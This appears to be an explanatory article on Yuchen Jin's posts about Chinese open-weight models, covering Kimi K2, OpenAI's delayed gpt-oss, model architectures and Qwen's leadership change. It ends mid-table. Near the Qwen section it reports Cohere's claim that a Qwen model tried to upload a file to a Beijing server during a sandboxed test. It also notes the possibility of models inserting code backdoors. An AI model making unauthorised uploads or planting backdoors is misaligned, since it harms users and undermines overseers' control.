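# Yuchen Jin on Kimi K2, Qwen and the Rise of Chinese Open Models

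## Yuchen Jin, Hyperbolic and open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Since early 2025, many of the strongest have come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues concluded in the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with foreign ones or even pulled ahead. People still argue over whether Chinese labs lead in open-weight AI, and by what measure.

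Yuchen Jin, a well-known participant in that argument, is a computer scientist and co-founder of Hyperbolic, a San Francisco company that sells computing power for AI. He posts on X as @Yuchenj_UW. His three most directly relevant posts discuss Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's delay of its own open model (July 2025), the departure of Qwen's technical lead (March 2026), and the lack of a competitive open lab in the United States (May 2026).

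Jin helped build a business that runs other companies' open models for paying customers, so he has seen firsthand what customers ask for and what the models cost to run. The business also does better when good open models are plentiful, and both his experience and this incentive matter in judging what he says.

### Jin's career

Jin worked on computer networks before he moved to AI. He studied at Huazhong University of Science & Technology in China and earned his doctorate under Arvind Krishnamurthy at the University of Washington, with a dissertation called *Systems for Analyzing Routing Policies and Localizing Faults in the Internet*. As an intern at Microsoft, he built BlameIt, a tool that identifies which network along the route is at fault when a customer's connection to Microsoft's Azure cloud slows down. Azure uses it in production, according to The Org, a directory of company staff.

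The two papers on Jin's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, belong to a different field, the software that trains and runs AI models. Hyperbolic (2024) describes both projects in a profile of Jin on its blog. One is an automatic scheduler for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters. Jin developed it at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where, according to the profile, it sped up training considerably. The other, Relax, is part of Apache TVM, an open-source compiler that translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Jin led Relax at OctoML (later OctoAI), the start-up he joined after his doctorate. His team there had six engineers, plus outside contributors from Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker Qualcomm and several American universities. They wanted the same model to run on many makes of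 chip.

This background is useful for judging what a model costs to run and what hardware it needs. It is less useful for judging why one lab trains better models than another, which is the subject of some of Jin's claims about Chinese and American labs.

Jin and the mathematician Jasper Zhang founded Hyperbolic in 2022. According to Fortune (2024), the company bought unused time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, from data centers and individual owners and sold it to developers. Zhang's pitch was that someone who uses a Mac for eight hours a day leaves it idle for the other sixteen. Hyperbolic had raised $20 million by December 2024 and announced a further $30 million in October 2026.

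Jin no longer seems to work at Hyperbolic day to day. Press reports in March 2026 still called him its chief technology officer, and so does AI Engineer's *Hyperbolic*, a conference organizer's company page last checked in August 2026. But Lambda's *GLM 5.2*, an article about a Z.ai model released in June 2026, gives his position as "MTS at Databricks", or member of technical staff at the data and AI company. The two firms were already connected through Databricks co-founder Reynold Xin, who became an adviser to Hyperbolic in May 2024 (Hyperbolic, 2024). Jin probably moved between March and the summer of 2026, so it is unclear which company employed him when he wrote the May 2026 post.

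### How a company earns money from models it did not make

Hyperbolic started with software for sharing idle GPUs. By its own account, it then added inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and later whole-GPU rental. The inference business makes the company's success depend on open models.

An inference provider downloads a model's weights, usually for free, and loads them onto GPUs it owns or rents. Customers send text over the internet and get the model's output back. The provider charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Its main cost is GPU time, which it pays for whether or not anyone is using the model, so its profit depends on keeping the GPUs busy with many customers' requests at once.

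Weights & Biases' *Z.AI GLM 5.2 inference overview* gives a typical price list for access to GLM-5.2, at $1.39 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A customer who sends Weights & Biases a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays about 1.4 cents for the input and 0.4 cents for the output, or 1.8 cents in all. Z.ai made the model but released it under the MIT license, which lets anyone sell access to it without paying Z.ai.

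A provider like Hyperbolic cannot sell a closed model unless the developer makes it a licensed partner. Each strong open release therefore gives it another product to sell, and each customer who decides that an open model is good enough is a possible buyer. So Jin benefits commercially when people think well of open models compared with closed ones. Whether he benefits when they prefer Chinese models to American ones is much less clear. A provider can host OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the same terms as Qwen, though Hyperbolic's work with the Qwen team did give it a link to one Chinese lab. I would therefore discount Jin's enthusiasm for openness somewhat more than his ranking of one open model against another.

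Jin's job gives him real but partial knowledge of how models are used. A provider can see which models customers request, how much hardware each one takes and which fail under load. Lambda, which also sells GPU time, cites a post in which Jin reported that more corporations were asking for GLM-5.2 for internal use, something few outsiders could have known. But people who go to a provider of open models have mostly decided to use one already, so the provider learns little from them about the many customers who stay with OpenAI or Anthropic.

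Free models also attract competing providers. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs new models on his blog, noted that on the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the marketplace OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Under the K3 license, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A year earlier, Moonshot had asked very large commercial users of Kimi K2 only to display the model's name. If other labs adopt similar terms, open models will be worth less to inference providers than they were when Jin co-founded one.

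In the 2024 profile, Jin's stated reasons for openness concern access, not rivalry between China and the United States. He recalled that he and his colleagues had struggled to get GPUs, as he had when he was a student, and had accepted this as a fact of life. Then he read a blog post from the TVM community and OctoAI showing that a consumer AMD graphics card could run Meta's Llama 2 at lower cost and with similar performance. Jin called this "a eureka moment". If models ran well on ordinary hardware everywhere, he said, it "could significantly increase access to supply for devs and researchers worldwide". His argument depends on open weights, because people can't run a closed model on their own graphics cards.

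### Open weights and open source

Jin, like many people in the industry, calls these models "open source", though strictly that term requires more than releasing the weights. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. Open source adds the training data and code, so that others can study the model properly or rebuild it from scratch. OLMo meets that standard, as does Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Lambert classes Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data.

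A company needs only the weights to run a model on its own machines or train it further on its own documents. A researcher also needs the training data to find out what the model learned from, or whether test questions leaked into its training. So a Chinese lead in open weights would not be a lead in open source in Lambert's sense.

MIT and Apache 2.0, the two common permissive licenses, let people use, change and sell a model more or less freely. Meinhardt and colleagues found Chinese developers moving toward such terms during 2025, with DeepSeek R1 under MIT and Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. In 2026, however, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive license with revenue conditions. Lambert does not count licenses with such conditions as open source, and Willison noticed that Moonshot, to its credit, describes K3 only as "open weight".

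### How mixture-of-experts works

Most of the large Chinese open models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which is why their sizes are given as a pair of numbers. A language model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token goes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

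Take a layer with eight experts that uses two for each token. A small network called the router reads the token's list of numbers, x, and gives each expert a score. Suppose experts 3 and 7 score highest. The router converts their two scores into shares that add up to 1, say 0.7 and 0.3, and the other six experts do nothing for this token. Experts 3 and 7 each process x, and the layer adds up their results in proportion:

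output = 0.7 × E₃(x) + 0.3 × E₇(x)

The result goes to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. The next token may take an entirely different path. Training sets the router's parameters along with the rest of the model's, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts, and an expert doesn't have to correspond to any topic a person would recognize. Some designs, including DeepSeek's, also have shared experts that process every token.

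Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. The router might send the next token to any expert, so a provider has to keep all of them loaded. Active parameters, the ones a single token passes through, determine how much computation each token takes, which is roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

Two Qwen models that Willison recorded show how much total and active parameter counts can differ. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active. At two bytes per parameter it should take up about 794 gigabytes, and its files total 807. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, so it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, and its files total 55.6 gigabytes. The larger model needs more than fourteen times the memory but only about two-thirds of the computation per token. Developers can reduce the memory needed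 by storing each parameter less precisely. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte each.

Meinhardt and colleagues link the design's popularity in China to American export controls on advanced chips, since it gets more performance out of limited computing power. It also suits inference providers, because thousands of customers can share the fixed cost of the memory and each token takes little computation. A single user has to bear the whole cost, and Willison estimated that running Kimi K2.5 at home would take two $10,000 Mac Studios. Anyone can download a model of that size, but most people will pay a company like Hyperbolic to run it.

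### Main releases, January 2025 to October 2026

The dates below come from Meinhardt and colleagues, Lambert and Willison. All the developers are Chinese except OpenAI.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| 11 July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| 28 July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
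| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Alibaba |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights promised by 4 November) | Moonshot AI |

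## Kimi K2 and OpenAI's delayed open model, July 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. After DeepSeek's success that January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Goldman recalled in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). OpenAI then planned to release an open model at the end of June. It missed that date, and Altman said the company needed more time because of unexpected research progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*.

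Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July. Later that day Altman announced a second delay to OpenAI's open model. He wrote on X that OpenAI had planned to launch it the following week but needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long that would take. He added that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. Gizmodo reported that some people online thought OpenAI had delayed the model because it was afraid K2 would outshine it. OpenAI did not confirm this.

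### Jin's post of 13 July

Jin responded to the rumor two days later. He called it "fun" but said he had heard a different story. He had heard that OpenAI's model was "super powerful" and much smaller than K2, with far fewer than a trillion parameters, and that OpenAI had run into "a big issue just before release". He called the reason "frankly absurd" and said he could not share it.

Jin named no source, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could check his claims. After the release, anyone could count the parameters and test the model. His claim of a late problem is harder to check, because only people at OpenAI would know what went wrong.

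In the post, Jin told his readers to expect a strong American release, but he did not rank Chinese labs against American ones. His company could sell access to both K2 and an open OpenAI model.

### How Moonshot built K2

*Kimi K2*, Moonshot's technical report (Bai, Bao et al., 2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active ones. Its router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. The design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but does slightly less computation per token. In small-scale experiments, Moonshot had found that adding experts kept improving the model even when the number of active parameters stayed the same.

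The team also halved the number of attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens matter to the current one. With 128 heads instead of 64, K2 would have needed 83% more computation to process a text of 128,000 tokens. In the team's tests, doubling the heads cut the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, some of which a language model had rewritten from existing text. To see whether rewriting helped, the team trained an early version of K2 on either original or reworded text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It scored 23.8% after reading the original text ten times, and 28.9% after reading ten different rewordings once each. For tool use, the team collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Simulated users set tasks that required these tools, and the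 team kept only the attempts that a judge model marked as successful.

The most discussed part of the training was the optimizer, the procedure that changes the parameters after each batch of text. Moonshot used Muon because in the company's earlier experiments, models trained with it had learned more from the same data and computing power than models trained with the standard AdamW. But at larger scale, Muon often made attention scores grow out of control.

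An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by two learned matrices, Wq and Wk, to get a query q and a key k. The score that determines how much token i draws on token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of each query and key. When Bai and colleagues trained a model with 53 billion total parameters using plain Muon, the highest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden jumps in the training error, and sometimes the model stops learning altogether.

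Their remedy, QK-clip, shrinks the two matrices whenever a head's scores get too high. Muon and QK-clip together make up MuonClip. For each head h, the optimizer takes the highest score over all pairs of tokens in the batch and compares it with a threshold τ, which was 100 for K2:

Sₕ = max (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

γₕ = min(1, τ / Sₕ)

Wq ← √γₕ × Wq, and Wk ← √γₕ × Wk

If a head's highest score is 400, γ is 100/400, or 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. The optimizer halves both matrices, which halves every query and key. Their product falls to a quarter of what it was, so the top score becomes 100. If the highest score is under 100, γ equals 1 and nothing changes. The team applied the step to each head separately because only a few heads had scores that grew too large. K2's heads also share one part of their keys. Changing that part would affect every head, so QK-clip multiplies the matching part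 of the query by γ instead.

During K2's training, the highest attention scores quickly reached the cap of 100, then settled lower after about 30% of the steps. The training loss never spiked.

### K2's scores against American models

Bai and colleagues tested every model with extended reasoning switched off, so none wrote out a long chain of working before answering. These are some of their results, in percent. The Claude scores for SWE-bench, AIME and GPQA are Anthropic's own.

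| Test | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs, one attempt) | 65.8 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 54.6 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 53.7 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.5 | 33.1 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.1 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 68.2 |
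| Tau2 retail (customer service with tools) | 70.6 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| Tau2 telecom (the same, for a phone company) | 65.8 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 38.6 | 16.9 |
| AceBench (tool use) | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 80.1 | 74.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 31.0 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 42.3 | 23.3 |

K2 did best in mathematics and competition-style programming. On the more realistic task of fixing bugs in existing software, it trailed both Claude models by about seven points and beat GPT-4.1 by eleven.

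Bai and colleagues overstate the tool-use results when they write that K2 substantially outperformed every rival on both Tau2 and AceBench. In their table, GPT-4.1 scores higher than K2 on AceBench. Claude Opus 4 beat K2 in two of the three Tau2 domains, and its unweighted average across the three was 66.3, compared with 64.3 for K2.

The rule against extended reasoning also excluded the strongest systems that American companies sold at the time, including OpenAI's o3. So the table supports the claim that K2 matched good American models without extended reasoning, but not that it matched the best American models overall. On LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on 17 July, after about 3,000 votes.

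### How Jin's claims compare with gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active. K2 has about nine times as many in total and uses about six times as many for each token. Jin was right that OpenAI's model was much smaller than K2, though this was a fairly safe claim, since K2 was about 50% larger than DeepSeek's biggest model.

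"Super powerful" is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) put the larger model close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. Goldman noted that OpenAI chose not to publish comparisons with Chinese open models and told reporters that others could run those tests. The table below compares OpenAI's published scores with Moonshot's. The companies ran their tests differently, so small gaps mean little. Users can set gpt-oss to reason briefly or at length, and the table gives scores for both settings.

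| Test | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 49.5 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, without tools | 75.1 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing in several languages) | 60.0 | 24.0 | 44.4 |

With long reasoning, gpt-oss-120b was far better than K2 at mathematics and somewhat better at science. With brief reasoning, it only matched K2 in mathematics and did worse on everything else. It also scored much lower on factual recall, with 16.8% on SimpleQA against K2's 31.0%. VentureBeat reported outside results for Aider Polyglot of 41.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 59.1% for K2, close to the companies' own figures.

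The testing firm Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model but placed it behind DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz cited one programmer who found the model "definitely smarter" than K2, R1 and Qwen 3, and another who thought it atrocious next to Kimi and Qwen. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, found that the 20-billion-parameter version matched or beat the larger one.

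Some of this disagreement probably came from the companies hosting the model. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, got 35.5% from gpt-oss-120b when OpenRouter chose the provider automatically and 40.2% when he chose it himself. But the low factual scores appear in OpenAI's own tests, so hosting can't explain them. Jin's description fits the model's mathematics and reasoning, especially for its size, but is too generous for the model as a whole.

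### Why OpenAI delayed

The model card supports Altman's explanation to some extent. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, as an attacker might, and measured how much they could help with biological weapons or hacking. It concluded that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI added K2 to its biological comparisons partway through, after Moonshot released it, so at least some safety work continued after 11 July.

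K2 made it easier for OpenAI to defend releasing gpt-oss. One of OpenAI's tests was whether gpt-oss would make open models significantly more dangerous in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, partly because K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking already scored at a similar level. Mowshowitz was not convinced, and thought one of the charts showed a potentially substantial jump.

Jin's "big issue" is unconfirmed, but none of this rules it out. A serious fault discovered late could have prompted the extra tests, or OpenAI could have fixed it alongside them. Gizmodo speculated about retraining, which it thought could push the launch close to the fall. The release came much sooner, 25 days after Altman's post, but that was still enough time for a good deal of retraining. The full training run for the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which about 3,500 chips could supply in 25 days.

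Jin had some support on the narrower question of whether K2 caused the delay. Nathan Lambert wrote in *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, a post on his blog Interconnects, that someone at OpenAI had told him the rumor was very likely false. An OpenAI employee has an obvious reason to say so, and Lambert and Jin may have heard the same story from the same circle of people. OpenAI had already missed one date before K2 came out, which is better evidence against the rumor because a second delay hardly needs a Chinese competitor to explain it.

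### What each model needs to run

The difference in size matters a great deal to a company like Hyperbolic. K2's files take up 1.03 terabytes, or about one byte per parameter. A common AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each:

8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

K2 does not fit, because its weights alone would fill almost 13 such chips. A provider would normally join two servers, which together have 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That leaves about 250 gigabytes for the data the model must hold while handling requests.

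OpenAI stores the 114.7 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b's experts at 4.25 bits each, a little over half a byte. Assuming two bytes for each of the remaining 2.1 billion, the sum is:

114.7 billion × 4.25 / 8 + 2.1 billion × 2 ≈ 65 GB

The published file size, 60.8 gibibytes, is also about 65 gigabytes. The model therefore fits on one 80-gigabyte chip with about 15 gigabytes to spare. A provider can start selling gpt-oss-120b with a single chip and add more as customers arrive, but it needs 16 of these chips before it can serve its first K2 customer.

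### Was K2 another "DeepSeek moment"?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people outside China first realized how good Chinese models had become. K2 prompted a similar discussion among specialists, and *'Another DeepSeek moment'* (Gibney, 2025) brought the comparison to readers of Nature.

Lambert thought the comparison was right. He wrote on Interconnects that K2 was now the best open model "by a clear margin", and that because it came from a different company, DeepSeek was not an isolated case. He thought Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was perhaps the best American open model, and that three Chinese organizations had released clearly more useful ones. But he expected the public to react more slowly than in January, because K2 did not let ordinary users watch a model reason, as R1 had, and people already knew that a final training run could be cheap.

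Zvi Mowshowitz, in a newsletter post also called *Kimi K2*, praised the model, especially its creative writing, which he thought might be the best available. But he warned against saying that a lab or country has "caught up" just because its new model leads in some respects. He thought K2 was not a frontier model overall and was not meant to be. He cited tests by Lech Mazur in which K2 came first for short stories but did badly on hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

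Lambert and Mowshowitz disagree less than their tone suggests. Lambert's strongest evidence is about open models, because K2 was well ahead of Llama 4 and OpenAI had not yet released gpt-oss. Mowshowitz's warning is about the frontier as a whole, where the leading models in July 2025 were closed. Lambert went further than his evidence when he wrote that China was approaching the absolute frontier or had "reached" it, because K2's published comparisons left out the best reasoning models.

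Developers adopted K2 quickly. Within days, Moonshot was handling more tokens on OpenRouter than Elon Musk's xAI. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who switch easily between models, so this is weak evidence about the wider market. Mowshowitz also pointed out that a token from a cheap model represents less money and computing than one from an expensive model.

### K2 Thinking, November 2025

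In November, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, a version of K2 with extended reasoning, which removed one of the main limits on these comparisons. It can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, such as web searches, and reason between them. Lambert reported in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that it beat the leading closed models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts online. GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on many other tests.

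These were Moonshot's own results, but the company tested the model in the form customers would use. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, it stored the experts' parameters at four bits each, which roughly doubled the speed, and ran every benchmark at that precision. Four-bit storage also saved memory. One converted copy took 658 gigabytes, and a developer ran it on two Mac Studio computers at about 15 tokens a second.

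Lambert largely agreed with people who said that open models had never been closer to closed ones. When pressed, he estimated the gap at four to six months or more. He also thought that comparing public models made Chinese labs look closer than they were, because they release models soon after training them, while Anthropic sometimes waits months. By July 2026 the gap looked even smaller in some areas. In blind tests, developers preferred Moonshot's Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

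A figure of $4.6 million for training K2 Thinking also spread widely. Willison (2025) quoted it from CNBC, which got it from one unnamed source and could not verify it. Moonshot's chief executive called the figure unofficial.

It is plausible for a single training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so K2's 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If each of Moonshot's Nvidia H800 chips performed 400 trillion operations a second, around 40% of its rated speed, the run would take 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $4.2 million.

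OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b also took 2.1 million chip-hours, on similar chips, and Mowshowitz put its cost at $4.2 million to $8.4 million at cloud prices. The $4.6 million figure is therefore poor evidence that Moonshot trains models much more cheaply than OpenAI. As Mowshowitz noted about gpt-oss, most of the real expense is in collecting the data and working out how to train the model.

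## Qwen and the departure of Junyang Lin, March 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team published models in many sizes, while Moonshot became known for one very large model. Developers often built their own products on Qwen models. Qwen's technical lead, Junyang Lin, resigned in March 2026, and Jin called it the "end of an era".

### Why developers built on Qwen

Alibaba launched Qwen in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Two years later the team released the Qwen3 range all at once. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* lists six dense models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 235 billion total parameters. The smallest of Meta's Llama 4 models had 109 billion. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes 218 gigabytes of memory, while the smallest Qwen3 takes 1.2 gigabytes and would fit on a phone.

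Qwen released all eight Qwen3 models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Nathan Lambert wrote that without Qwen and DeepSeek, the best open models were Llama and Google's Gemma, which both had much more restrictive licenses (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Qwen also released new versions quickly, with ten open models in its release log between 16 February and 22 April 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* that one of them, with 2 billion parameters, can reason and read images, and that its files total 4.57 gigabytes, or 1.27 gigabytes compressed.

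Companies train these models further on their own data. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*, which translates reports from the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr, says the code-editor company Cursor is one of them and that many Chinese robotics firms start from Qwen's image-reading models. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5 for some of the small models it made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

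Estimates of how many models derive from Qwen differ. In March 2026, Caixin Global reported more than 200,000. That month, Luong's (2026) *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, counted over 100,000 on Hugging Face and called Qwen the largest model family there. Alibaba's own figure was above 300,000 by August, according to Rai's (2026) *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. A derivative can be a serious product or just a compressed copy, so these totals are a better measure of Qwen's popularity with developers than of its commercial use. Download counts are also imperfect, since an automated system may fetch the same files repeatedly. Even so, Alibaba's lead is large. It claimed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

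Some companies avoid Qwen because it is Chinese. Companies can keep their data away from Alibaba by running the weights on their own machines, but Willison pointed out that as long as the training data is secret, nobody can rule out a model inserting a back door into code it writes. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells competing models, said that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

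### Jin's post of 3 March

Lin announced his resignation on X at 00:11 on 4 March, Beijing time: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Jin posted while it was still 3 March in San Francisco, calling it the "end of an era." Wenting Zhao, a research scientist on the Qwen team, used almost the same phrase. Jin recalled launching Qwen3-Next on Hyperbolic while Lin's team was still online at 6am in Beijing, and credited Lin with connecting Qwen to developers around the world.

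When Jin wrote that Qwen had "lost its tech lead", he meant Lin. The Japanese news site Gigazine mistranslated the phrase as the loss of a technological lead, but Jin did not claim that Qwen had fallen behind its competitors.

His post was a tribute from a business partner. An undated listing by Artificial Analysis shows two models on sale at Hyperbolic, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 480B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen model scored 25 on the firm's intelligence index and cost $2.00 per million tokens, while the Llama model scored 14 and cost $0.40. The listing shows that Hyperbolic relied on Qwen for the stronger of its two products, but it is a poor basis for comparing Chinese and American models because the Llama model is older and about a seventh of the size.

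### What it took to launch Qwen3-Next

A release like Qwen3-Next could have both a lab and an inference provider working at 6am. Qwen released it on 11 September 2025 and describes it as an "ultra-sparse" mixture-of-experts model with "hybrid attention". It has 80 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, so each token uses less than 4% of the model, compared with more than 9% for the largest Qwen3 model.

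The attention was the harder part for a provider. An ordinary attention layer stores a key and a value for each token it has processed, where the value holds the information that later tokens draw from that token. This store, called the KV cache, is ten times as large after 100,000 tokens as after 10,000. A hybrid model keeps some ordinary layers and replaces the rest with layers that need less memory. In Qwen3-Next, the replacement layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention.

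A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a single matrix, S, as its memory of the text so far. For each token it computes a key k, a value v and a query q, along with two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. It then takes three steps:

S ← α × S

S ← S + β × (v − S k) kᵀ

output = S q

The first step shrinks everything in the memory slightly. In the second step, S k is the value the memory holds under the key k, and the layer moves that value part of the way toward the new one. Suppose the memory holds 10 under some key of length 1, and the new token has the same key and a value of 5. With α = 0.9, the 10 shrinks to 9. With β = 0.5, the layer closes half the gap between 9 and 5 and stores 7. The third step reads the memory with the query.

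S stays the same size however long the text gets. If three layers in four are of this kind, the KV cache is a quarter of its usual size, and the provider can serve more customers with long documents on the same chips. S blurs old information together, but the remaining ordinary layers make up for this because they can still look up any earlier token exactly.

Programs that serve models, such as vLLM and SGLang, need code for each type of layer. Much of their speed comes from managing the KV cache well. For example, if a thousand requests begin with the same instructions, the program can compute the keys and values for those instructions once and reuse them. This is harder with S because each token overwrites the matrix, so the program can return to the end of the shared instructions only if it saved a copy of S at that point. The new layers also need their own fast routines for the chip.

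A provider that wants to sell such a model on release day therefore needs the weights and working code in advance. Its engineers check that their version gives the same answers as the lab's, then test it under heavy load. When the outputs don't match, the people who designed the layer can usually find the error fastest. 6am in Beijing was 3pm in San Francisco, so Lin's team had stayed up through the night to be available during Hyperbolic's working day. This effort became more worthwhile with later Qwen models, since Qwen3.5 also combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse experts, according to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*.

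### Why Lin left

Lin resigned while Alibaba was planning to break up his team. According to reports translated by Geopolitechs, Qwen had its own groups for pre-training (the first, longest stage of training), post-training (which teaches the model to follow instructions and reason) and infrastructure. Tongyi Lab, the part of Alibaba Cloud that housed Qwen, wanted to separate these groups and merge them with other teams, which would have left Lin with less to manage. He had argued for a year that the groups should work more closely together. Qwen3-Next is a fair example of why, since its new kind of layer affects everyone from the researchers who train the model to the engineers who make it run fast.

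Some people at Alibaba also asked whether open releases were costing it sales of paid access to its models. They had reason to worry about inference providers like Hyperbolic. ByteDance, a major competitor in the cloud market, kept its models closed. LatePost also reported that some executives called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product".

Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left on the same day as Lin and joined ByteDance on 12 March, according to Tech Buzz China's *YU Bowen (郁博文)* (2026). Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, had gone to Meta in January. Willison thought Lin might have left because Alibaba put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed this. The Chinese reports support only part of this account. They say the researcher, Zhou Hao, was taking over Yu's job and that his exact role was still under discussion.

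Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, met the team on the afternoon of 4 March. Managers told them that the company was expanding Qwen and would give it more resources, and admitted that they had explained the changes badly. Staff asked why outside start-ups could buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen ran short. Zhou Jingren, the cloud unit's technology chief, cited historical reasons. Caixin Global reports that in January Lin had put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within three to five years at about 20%, partly because of the gap in investment.

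Who decided to make Qwen open matters for its future as an open model. Former employees told 36Kr, as KrASIA reported, that Lin and an earlier leader, Zhou Chang, had pushed for openness in 2023. Caixin Global's sources said that Zhou Jingren had set the policy. If both accounts are right, Alibaba lost a strong advocate of openness but kept the executive who had approved it.

### Qwen without Lin

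Within two days of the resignation, Alibaba said publicly that it would keep releasing open models. Willison hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be the team's "swan song". For each series, the table shows the largest general-purpose model whose weights Alibaba published.

| Series | Total parameters | Active parameters | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
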